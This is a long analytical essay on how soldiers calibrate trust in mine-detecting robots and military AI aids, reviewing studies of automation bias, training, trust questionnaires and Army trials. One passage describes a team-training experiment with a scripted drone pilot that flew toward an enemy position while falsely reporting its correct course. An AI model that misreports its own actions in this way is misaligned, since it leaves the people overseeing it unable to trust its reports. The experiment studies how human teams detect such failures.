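Calibrated trust gives the soldier a good estimate of these chances, but he also has to consider how much harm each mistake would do. In the earlier calculation, losing a loaded robot was 19 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, so a stop is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mine is above 5 per cent.

An alarm is well above that threshold on either kind of ground, so the robot should stop. Soldiers may complain, correctly, that the alarms are nearly always false, but ignoring them would still be a mistake.

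When a robot gives no warning, the risk is well below 5 per cent on either kind of ground, so the soldier should let it drive on. This is true even under the leaves, where the platoon will lose many more robots, because stopping to check every stone would be worse for the platoon, at least by these figures.

The answer changes when people follow the robots on foot. Suppose a missed mine now does 200 times as much harm as a needless stop, so that checking becomes worthwhile when the chance of a mine reaches about 0.5 per cent. On familiar ground, an object the detector doesn't flag has a 0.2 per cent chance of being a mine, so the soldier can still go on without checking. Under the leaves, the chance is 0.9 per cent, and someone should check. The soldier's trust in the detector may be equally accurate in all these cases, but how much he relies on it should differ.

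Whether to stop for an alarm also depends on how common mines are. In a quiet sector where one object in 1,000 is a mine, about one in 112 of the same detector's alarms is correct. That is below 5 per cent, so coming to a full stop for every alarm would do more harm than good, and the robot could slow down and send a picture instead. A unit that moves from a quiet sector to a mined one therefore has to change how it treats alarms, even if the robot and its software stay the same.

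### How trust moves

Soldiers' trust rises and falls with what they see the robot do, not through a calculation like this. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) describes these changes with a simple formula. The model keeps two running totals, one for good experiences and one for bad. Expected trust is the good total divided by the sum of both, so it is always between 0 and 1. Statisticians call the distribution used in this model a Beta distribution.

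Each success adds a fixed amount to the good total, and each failure adds a different amount to the bad total. The amounts differ because failures usually affect trust more than successes do. Suppose a soldier starts with totals of 8 and 2, adds 1 for a success and adds 3 for a failure:

```
start                    8 / (8 + 2)    = 0.80
after nine successes    17 / (17 + 2)   = 0.89
after one failure       17 / (17 + 5)   = 0.77
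```

Although the robot succeeded nine times out of ten, more often than the soldier expected, he ended up trusting it less than when he started. Even with more experience, his trust settles at 0.75 if the robot keeps succeeding 90 per cent of the time. The robot would have to succeed about 96 per cent of the time for his trust to settle at 0.90.

This is a mistake if the number is meant to estimate how often the robot succeeds, because 0.75 is too low. But a lost robot harms the platoon more than a delivered load helps it, so a soldier who gives failures extra weight may be including that harm in his trust. It would be safer to judge the robot's success rate and the harm of failure separately, since the harm changes from mission to mission.

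In the model, an early failure also lowers trust more than a later one, because the soldier has less good experience with the robot to offset it. A failure at the start lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.62, while the same failure after 90 successes lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.95.

In *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021), Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is a good fit for such a simple formula, though it predicts the trust people reported, not what they did.

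With fixed amounts, the order of events doesn't affect the final number, so nine successes and one failure give 0.77 no matter when the failure happens. But in Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulation, first impressions lasted. A robot that begins badly may therefore take longer to win a soldier's trust than the model predicts.

The hardest part of applying the model to the track is deciding what counts as a success. If the soldier counts whole runs, his trust in a robot that delivers nine loads out of ten ends at 0.77. If he counts alarms, one run with a real mine and five tins takes his trust from 0.80 to 0.35. He then has nothing to count when the robot is correctly silent, or in most cases when it misses a mine. His trust therefore falls with annoying false alarms but hardly changes with missed mines, which are dangerous, and wet leaves would barely affect it.

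### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias is either acting on a machine's output when it is wrong or missing something because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output when it is right.

Air defence provides well-known cases of both too much trust and too little. In 2003, three people died in two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and continued because of an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988 when, under extreme stress, they rejected the AEGIS system's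 correct identification of an aircraft as a civilian airliner.

Accidents are poor evidence of how often crews make each error, because nobody investigates the cases where a crew was right to follow or overrule the machine. Four recent studies have tried to measure this.

### Nine thousand adults

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden.

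In all but a few rounds, most participants received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The advice came from a source described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The source either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly fit this pattern. Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields. The evidence about the most knowledgeable people is limited, since only 25 participants answered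 both of the survey's questions about AI correctly.

Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answer on AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

Some of the changed answers were corrections, so changing an answer isn't the same as automation bias. The advice was right only half the time, whatever the participants had been told about testing, and they got no feedback that could have revealed this. A participant who believed that a tested source must be reliable was reasoning sensibly but was wrong. The experiment shows who takes advice more readily, but it can't show whose trust was calibrated.

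### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets followed bad advice less often than the civilians. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets changed to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

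The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds. These figures look too high. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Since the paper counts advice as followed only when a person changed their answer, it would have scored this agreement as rejection. If so, the true rate of algorithm aversion is lower, and the comparison between the two groups is unreliable.

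The paper also gives two sets of rates for how often people changed their answers after any advice, good or bad. Its summary tables give 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but its discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The tables leave out rounds without advice, in which nobody could change an answer, but this accounts for little of the difference, since including them would lower the cadets' rate only to about 12 per cent. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the civilians, so the comparison holds, but neither cadet figure is a reliable estimate of how often young officers change their minds.

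Within the lower set, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the source had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, since a soldier should care more about how well a system has been tested than about what kind of system it is. The civilians did not distinguish between the two levels of testing.

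Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including AI training, may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI chatbots came into everyday use in between. The researchers argue that the difference in timing matters little, because identifying an aircraft takes no technical knowledge and the average person still knows little about AI. Yet they say that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI "undoubtedly" comes from those three years.

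The cadets and civilians differed in other ways too. West Point selects its cadets, and all of them attended an American institution. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores and sex, but it can't adjust for everything that leads a person to West Point. To show that training caused the difference, researchers would have to test similar cadets at the same time, only some of whom had had the training.

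### Israeli personnel and Australian trainees

Israeli researchers studied a task closer to the work of serving soldiers. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system that the military uses to help choose targets. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, all 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel. They tended to reject the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

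*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

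The gap between the two sources shows that participants preferred intelligence from officers to intelligence from software. This preference is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the software was at least as reliable as the officers. Closing the gap with more detail isn't necessarily an improvement, because if the software was less reliable, the extra detail made people readier to approve its mistakes.

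Reports from Gaza seem to contradict the experiments. War on the Rocks cites whistleblower accounts, published by +972 Magazine, that operators very rapidly approved targets suggested by AI. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, a fast approval may show what an operator's orders allowed rather than how much he trusted the machine.

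The Australian study comes closest to the situation of a soldier watching a robot's camera. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers operate a simulated remote weapon that protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The stranger might carry a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

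The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. If the researchers used a standard logit model, their estimates for the sharper version of one series imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he carried a rifle and about 29 per cent of the time when he carried a camera. Trainees should have held fire when he carried a camera, so correct labels could have prevented many mistakes, but they had no measurable effect.

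Dobos and colleagues suggest that telling the trainees the labels could be wrong may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The researchers also point to people's tendency to prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

### Why the results differ

These studies presented people with different problems, as the table shows.

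| Study | Could participants check for themselves? | Was there a right answer? | What did they know about the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Yes, except when a key feature was hidden | Yes, friendly or hostile | Whether it had been extensively tested |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Only from the intelligence they received | The comparison was between sources | More or less detail behind its advice |
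| Dobos and colleagues | Yes, on video | Yes, under the rules of engagement | That its labels could be wrong |

The stakes are one likely reason for the differences. Misidentifying an aircraft in a survey harms no one, while the Israeli participants imagined killing civilians, and they were most reluctant to follow the software when doing so would have killed the most. Shereshevsky notes that people are often slow to rely on machines in high-risk decisions, a point missing from much of the legal writing on automation bias.

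Expertise also affects how much a soldier relies on advice. People who do a task well need less of it, as the practice scores in Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggest, and trainees who had practised shooting scenarios may have felt that they needed no labels. Such confidence protects a soldier at tasks he is skilled in, but it leads him to reject good advice when he only feels skilled, as Kahneman did when he assessed officer candidates.

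None of the studies let participants learn from experience whether the advice was good. In the field, soldiers do learn, and a soldier whose robot has been right for a month is more likely to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

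Explanations had their clearest effect in the Israeli experiments, where they gave participants something to assess besides the name of the source. This fits the finding on planning software that showing reasons helps people more than showing only confidence figures. The Australian labels named an object without giving a reason, so a trainee could only choose whether to believe them.

### From advice on a screen to a robot on the track

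In all these experiments, people made decisions with advice from a machine, and a cadet who ignored the AI kept his own answer. A soldier who ignores a moving robot is instead accepting its decisions. Someone who is reluctant to take advice from a screen may still rely heavily on a robot just because he is busy.

The cadets and civilians also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The resupply soldier usually has no view when the robot's picture appears, and he forms one with the box already drawn around the suspicious patch. The robot can therefore influence his first judgement, which the experiment deliberately prevented.

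Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also could not measure errors of omission. Participants always received advice before they could change an answer, so nobody could miss something because a machine gave no warning. Omission is the error most likely to kill someone in a platoon that follows mine-detecting robots. The low rates of automation bias at West Point therefore provide little reassurance about such errors.

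A robot's presence may also matter in ways that a survey can't reproduce. Soldiers grow attached to robots, but not to a label on a screen. Soldiers near a robot also see its failures firsthand and may be hurt by them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites research showing that military personnel distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises commanders.

In 2017, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider reported that American personnel who direct air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. If the preference is real, soldiers may rely on a robot less when they are in the most danger, regardless of its record.

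The experiments are most useful for understanding the moment when one of the platoon's robots stops and sends a soldier a picture to judge. Much like the participants, the soldier then has advice, a few seconds and a chance to look for himself. The experiments are a much weaker guide to the hour of driving between pictures.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys of officers have found many of the same concerns. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare officers for the highest ranks. He describes the results in *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) and in the later article. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in each technology. The descriptions varied in nine respects, such as precision, purpose, human control and expected civilian deaths.

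On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technologies and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers trusted AI more when it collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when a person kept some control. International regulation also raised their trust. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent for strike systems that had no human to hold accountable.

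A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission.

Lushenko's finding need not conflict with Kahn and colleagues' finding that West Point cadets followed bad advice less often than civilians. Lushenko compared cadets with older officers and asked about trust in general, while Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians and observed how they responded to particular pieces of advice.

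The West Point data show that trust in AI and reliance on it can be only loosely related. Cadets and civilians scored almost the same on a general scale of trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the cadets changed their answers much less often. After the researchers controlled for the other differences, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether he followed wrong advice.

Lushenko's descriptions also stated how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died. A soldier on the track does not have this information. An officer may sincerely say they would refuse to trust any system below 95 per cent and still rely on a detector that finds 60 per cent of the mines, because the screen looks the same as it did when the detector found 90 per cent. Attitude surveys can show which robots officers will want to buy and what rules they will want to attach to them, but are of little use for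 predicting how a corporal will use one in the field.

### Reliability and fit

In *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues that armies should judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures suits the place where it has to work, instead of asking whether a model is reliable enough to trust. He calls this cognitive fit. It depends on whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, reaches plausible explanations, and can change its picture of the situation in response to feedback.

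One of his reasons is that reliable machines can make people careless. Citing John Zerilli and colleagues, he notes that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because occasional failures keep people alert.

A detector that finds more mines when tested alone can do worse when a soldier checks its alarms. Suppose one detector finds 90 per cent of the mines but raises so many false alarms that the soldier starts checking the pictures carelessly and dismisses one in five of the real mines it finds. Together they catch 72 per cent. A second detector finds only 80 per cent of the mines but raises a fifth as many false alarms, so the soldier checks the pictures properly and dismisses only one real mine in twenty. Together they catch 76 per cent.

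Shereshevsky illustrates a related concern about targeting by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that finds 50 in a day. Even if every target were lawful and every officer's trust calibrated, an army could destroy far more than it used to, because its limited capacity to find targets once held it back. His argument is theoretical, without experimental evidence, but it shows that a system can be reliable in each case and still have bad effects overall.

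Fit is much harder to measure than reliability, which is the main weakness of Pfaff's proposal. A commander can require a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and reject a detector that fails to meet them. But "good fit" could become an excuse for a poor detector that the crew has grown used to.

Pfaff accepts that reliability is a suitable standard for software that identifies objects, since people can check its answers and retrain it. The mine detector is software of this kind, although to find the mines it missed, someone has to probe ground the robot has already passed. Reliability is a poorer standard for predictions about the enemy or recommended plans, because a good plan may fail and a bad one may succeed by luck. If the robot's software proposed the lane behind the houses because it predicted that the enemy had mined only the main track, the soldier could not decide from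 a hit rate whether to believe it. He would need to know what the prediction was based on, and whether anyone would notice in time if it was wrong.

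## Training the team and testing its trust

A soldier can match his trust to a robot's reliability only if he has seen it fail as well as succeed. The worst failures are rare, and some, such as a mine the detector misses, show nothing on his screen. Instructors therefore have to cause failures deliberately, and assessors have to check that the soldier's trust and actions change as they should.

### Four stages of training

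Training can run in four stages: a briefing on the robot's limits, practice in a simulator, field practice with planted failures, and a review after each exercise.

The briefing should tell the resupply soldier that wet leaves hide mines from the detector and that his screen won't change when this happens. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that a unit also decide, before the mission, when control will pass from the robot to a person, for example when an unreliable drone has to fly near civilians. They leave open whether people should learn all this hours, days or weeks beforehand.

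In a simulator, soldiers can practise dealing with a jammed link twenty times in an afternoon, and a robot can drive into a simulated crowd without hurting anyone. Field practice adds weather, mud and real machines. The instructor lays dummy mines and sets the detector to ignore some of them, freezes a robot's position on the map, or cuts the radio link. The soldiers know that there will be failures, but not when they will happen.

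Planted failures can also mislead. A soldier who sees the detector miss five mines in a day may decide that it is much worse than it is. At the review, the instructor should say which failures he planted and give the detector's real record on that kind of ground.

Armies call this an after-action review. The team discusses what should have happened, what did happen and why, but a robot can't explain what it was doing. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, tested a replay meant to show this. In their experiment, 66 people supervised two simulated ground vehicles, took over driving when one needed help and corrected its mistakes in flagging objects. Between two missions, each person reviewed four of their tasks with an experimenter. One group watched a replay that coloured each vehicle by its state,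 such as self-driving or stopped, and displayed the person's own steering and braking. Another watched a plain screen recording, and the rest heard a spoken account.

All three groups improved, and their performance did not differ significantly. The coloured replay helped most by improving awareness of what the vehicles were doing among people who had started with little of it. No group went without a review, so practice alone may explain the general improvement. A platoon without special software loses little by using a screen recording, though the coloured replay might be worth keeping for soldiers who keep losing track of their robots.

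### Warning people or practising with them

A briefing may change what people say about a machine without changing how well they work with it. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared two kinds of training. Each of the 30 teams had two participants and a "synthetic" pilot, who was actually a researcher following a script in another room. The teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. One participant planned the route, the other took the pictures, and only the pilot could steer.

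All the teams had a slide lesson and a 40-minute practice mission, with changes for two of the three groups:

| Group | What was different |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing; these teams learned the basic tasks |
| Coordination | The pilot prompted teammates for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60, and sent its own sooner |
| Limitations | The slides warned that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes; in practice it answered late, and a researcher told the team to send the message again |

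Each team then flew five 40-minute missions. The first was trouble-free, and the researchers planted two failures in each of the others. Some were equipment failures, such as a blank screen or a cut message channel. In others, the pilot itself misunderstood messages or, in a simulated cyberattack, flew towards an enemy position while reporting the correct course. Teams had between five and a half and ten minutes to recover and take a good photograph.

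Teams with coordination training overcame more of the pilot's failures than the control teams and handled targets faster. They also offered more information for each request they made, although the pilot had modelled this for only one practice mission. Teams that had learned about the pilot's limitations did no better than the control teams. Neither kind of training helped with equipment failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected training on the pilot's limitations to help with the pilot's mistakes, and coordination training to help with equipment failures.

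The warnings did affect trust. After the last mission, the warned teams agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other two groups, whose trust had fallen more after the failures. There was no such difference on a longer questionnaire. The researchers read the steady rating as a sign that trust was well calibrated, but they did not compare it with how often the pilot was right. The pilot had made a serious mistake in each of the last four missions, so steady trust may have been too high.

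The participants also had few ways to act on calibrated trust, because they could not fly the drone themselves and could only persist with the pilot or give up. The resupply soldier can drive by hand, send the drone or call a scout, so knowing when the detector is weak should help him choose. With ten teams in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

The result is a good reason for the platoon to rehearse messages as well as limits. When a robot stops, the soldier should tell the platoon, without being asked, what the robot found, how long the delay will be and what he needs from them. Instructors should also vary the disruptions. Johnson and colleagues suspect that their coordination teams had learned one routine well but had not practised improvising another. They cite earlier work in which disrupting the routine during training prepared all-human teams for new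 conditions.

### Soldiers who train their own robots

Some officers want soldiers to help train the machine too. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* describes a proposal that Major Daniel Yurkovich of the US Marine Corps wrote at the Naval Postgraduate School. Each infantry Marine would receive a game console and a robot with a removable AI unit. The unit would start with roughly what a Marine knows on leaving infantry school. The Marine would teach it in a virtual environment, watching how his corrections changed its behaviour, and plug it into the physical robot for exercises and operations.

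Yurkovich argues that Marines distrust systems they neither understand nor train with daily, and his scheme would address both problems. But his experiment was inconclusive. A Marine who has taught a robot may also trust it because it is his, whether or not it works.

Letting each Marine train his own robot would make testing much harder. Thirty Marines would soon have thirty different robots, and testing one would be little guide to the others. A Marine could also pass on his bad habits to his robot, and his replacement would inherit a machine trained by someone else. It would be safer for soldiers to collect the pictures and corrections, and for engineers to build one version from them and test it before the whole unit receives it.

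The same article reports that a significant majority of 800 Australian officer cadets and midshipmen surveyed would not be willing to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. It presents this as evidence that front-line personnel are more apprehensive than their commanders, but the respondents were still in training. By contrast, the American cadets in Lushenko's research were more trusting than senior officers.

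### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. The most popular questionnaire is the one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate how far they agree with twelve statements about a system, such as that it is dependable or that it is deceptive.

The trust scale by Jian and colleagues is more popular than its quality warrants. Reviewers for George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published whole statements, without reporting how they turned one into the other. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale skews answers towards the positive end. Jian's group also treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, whereas later analyses, including one by the Army Research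 Laboratory (2024), treat them as two factors. A single average would hide the fact that a soldier trusts one function but distrusts another.

The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) is shorter. Porter and Fealing (2022) explain in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* that researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed it because they had previously been able to judge trust only by watching how much people relied on a system. Four of its nine items cover how well a person understands the system, and five cover how well it performs. Comparing the two sets of scores helps an instructor identify a soldier who rates the detector's performance high but his own understanding low, and so trusts a system whose behaviour he can't predict.

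Trust questionnaires don't all measure the same thing. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Sato, Braitman and colleagues, 2024) compared Jian's scale with one based on Lee and See's theory and found that each captured a separate construct. A unit that changes questionnaires between trials therefore can't tell whether trust has changed.

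An assessor judges calibration by comparing a soldier's trust with the robot's performance, but a trust rating of 5 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent in mines found. A forecast of the robot's performance is easier to compare. If the soldier predicts that the robot will find 18 of the 20 dummy mines on a lane and it finds 12, he trusts it too much on that terrain.

### Behaviour and bodily signals

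Assessors can also record how often a soldier checks a picture, overrides a route or takes the controls, and how long he hesitates first. These measures don't depend on his honesty or choice of words. Webb and Hunt suggest that frequent reliance with few interventions may indicate strong trust. But a busy soldier may also rely on a robot he doubts. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (2025) adds that operators at a distance must rely on the machine more because they have less information, so a soldier's reliance may depend on where he is.

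A soldier's overrides help an assessor judge trust only when the assessor knows whether the robot was right. In normal operations nobody knows this for most decisions, so a test has to mix proposals known to be sound with proposals known to be flawed.

Where people work beside robots, their movements may help to measure their trust. In an experiment that Webb and Hunt describe, 22 people each worked with two robots in a test area of about 200 square metres. The researchers tracked everyone's movements and in one condition interrupted communication with the robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, and the method wouldn't work for a soldier whose robots are 4 km away.

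Bodily signals can be measured from second to second without interrupting anyone, and researchers have linked trust to brain activity, heart rate, sweating and eye movements. But *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (2025) notes that trust can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from other measures. A soldier's heart races when a shell lands, whether or not he trusts the robot. Gaze is also ambiguous. Webb and Hunt cite work in which people fixed their eyes more on their surroundings after a robot broke their trust, but they also say that longer fixations could indicate either security or uncertainty. For now, these methods belong in the laboratory.

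### The Army's trust programme

The US Army has tried several of these methods together on soldiers with real equipment. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on its work on armed robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, mostly infantry.

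| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with the robots expected in 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used an armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought a mock enemy over three weeks, by day and night |
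| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18) or trained with the armed four-legged robot (6) |

The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones draw mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little soldiering experience. With help from experienced soldiers at West Point, they asked people to compare the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire.

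They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. If a questionnaire measures trust, its trust questions should group together and count in the same direction. The analysis gave four groups. Three made sense: whether the device works and follows the mission plan, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. In the fourth, positive questions about trust counted negatively. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, possibly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The analysis used data from 67 soldiers across three events, a small number for this method, so the groups may change with more data.

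For the live-fire event, the researchers divided the 18 soldiers in the drone exercise into three groups, which were meant to see the system succeed to different degrees. It ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers managed to set the weapon's sights and complete a round of practice.

The researchers rightly call the broken drones an important data point on trust, but the breakages also ended the trial early, just when trust was likely to change most. Anyone running such a trial should bring spare machines and question the soldiers as soon as a machine breaks. Otherwise the results will come mostly from the hours when everything worked.

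The programme was well sequenced. The researchers built their virtual environment from the terrain, problems and mistakes of the earlier events, and they questioned one drone platoon before training, after it, and again after the platoon and company missions. They also lived with a unit for a month while its operators wore recorders and body cameras. They have published their methods but few results, so this work does not yet show whether soldiers' trust in armed robots matches what the robots can do.

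Mezzacappa (2025), in *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, reports that soldiers advising engineers most often asked for simple, reliable equipment that doesn't slow the unit down. They also wanted emergency stops and a display of the system's status. One wrote, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me." Many doubted that voice commands would work in the chaos of battle.

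### The Fort Carson gunnery trials

An older trial shows why scores and trust need to be measured separately. In the Army's 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, the crews of the robotic combat vehicles also fired the vehicles' weapons on a gunnery range. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports four crews' results over seven engagements, each scored out of 100, with 70 needed to qualify. Three crews scored between 600 and 685 in total. The fourth crew, the least experienced, scored 299 because it was slow to find and engage its targets.

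Trust was nevertheless low. On a scale from 1 to 7, the robotic vehicle's drivers rated its trustworthiness 1.6 on average, and its gunners rated it 3.5. Soldiers did many tasks by hand despite substantial training. They doubted the systems' safety and reliability, and the vehicles drove slowly in autonomous mode.

The crews' low trust may have been well calibrated, since the equipment was at an early stage and had technical faults. They had avoided much of the automation, so their good scores are mostly evidence of their own skill and only weak evidence that the autonomy worked.

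Gunners also rated the vehicle's self-driving as poor, although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners had picked up the drivers' opinion. Assessors should therefore question crew members separately, before they discuss the run.

### From the simulator to the field

Much of the evidence on human-robot teams comes from simulators, and a direct comparison published in September 2026 suggests that people's scores in a simulator may carry over to the real world better than their habits do. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) had 28 people act as guards on a university campus. Two patrolling robots watched server rooms in separate buildings and sent alerts when a "hacker" appeared. The participant had to walk there to stop the hacker, and also keep the servers cool.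 Half did this in the real buildings and half on a screen, in a virtual copy with the same floor plans, the same robot speeds and each person's own walking speed.

Performance, trust and situation awareness did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 14 people in each, that rules out only large differences. The groups behaved quite differently. In the real buildings, most people stayed in the monitoring room and left when they had to. On the screen, more people patrolled and tried to guess where the next intruder would appear. People in the real buildings found the work more physically demanding, and those at the screen found it more mentally demanding.

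The groups also based their trust on different things. People who shared a room with the robots wanted to see the intruders for themselves, and described the robots as "glorified security cameras" or "pagers". Those at the screen judged the robots by the accuracy of their alerts, and more often called them assistants. These findings are less reliable than the scores because they come from interviews, and the researchers who coded the interviews knew which group each person was in.

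The platoon can learn its screens, drills and messages in a simulator, where soldiers can also practise with failures that would be too dangerous to stage for real. It should measure in the field how often a soldier checks a robot, where he positions himself and how many robots he can handle, because a guard on foot may stay put to save effort, a choice that a person at a keyboard never faces. The study included no danger, mud or military training, so the gap between simulator and field is probably wider for a platoon under fire.

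### Simulated people

Some studies of trust use agent-based simulations instead of human participants. A programmer creates artificial people and robots, gives them rules for how trust rises and falls, and observes the results. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of two to ten members and compared the results with a meta-analysis of experiments on people. The strength of the effects fell within the expected range for four of eight influences on trust, though the influences' order of importance was roughly right.

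In Kalluri's simulation, the unreliable robot earned the most trust (73 out of 100), though its team completed only a third of its tasks. This may be a fault in the model's rules, because the experiments on people found that a robot's performance affects trust more than anything else does. Failures in the simulation also lowered trust less in total than successes raised it, which is the opposite of the pattern in people.

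Such a model is useful for finding questions to put to real teams and takes almost no resources to run, but it shouldn't count as evidence of how soldiers behave. Guo and Yang, by contrast, checked their formula against trust that real people reported.

### After a failure

If the lead robot drives over a mine, the soldier may no longer want to send the other one. Researchers have tried to restore trust by having machines apologise, explain, deny the fault or promise to do better. Webb and Hunt cite a review in which apologies worked better soon after the failure, explanations were less effective after severe failures, and no method worked best overall. Kalluri cites an experiment in which none of these methods fully restored trust in a robot after three failures.

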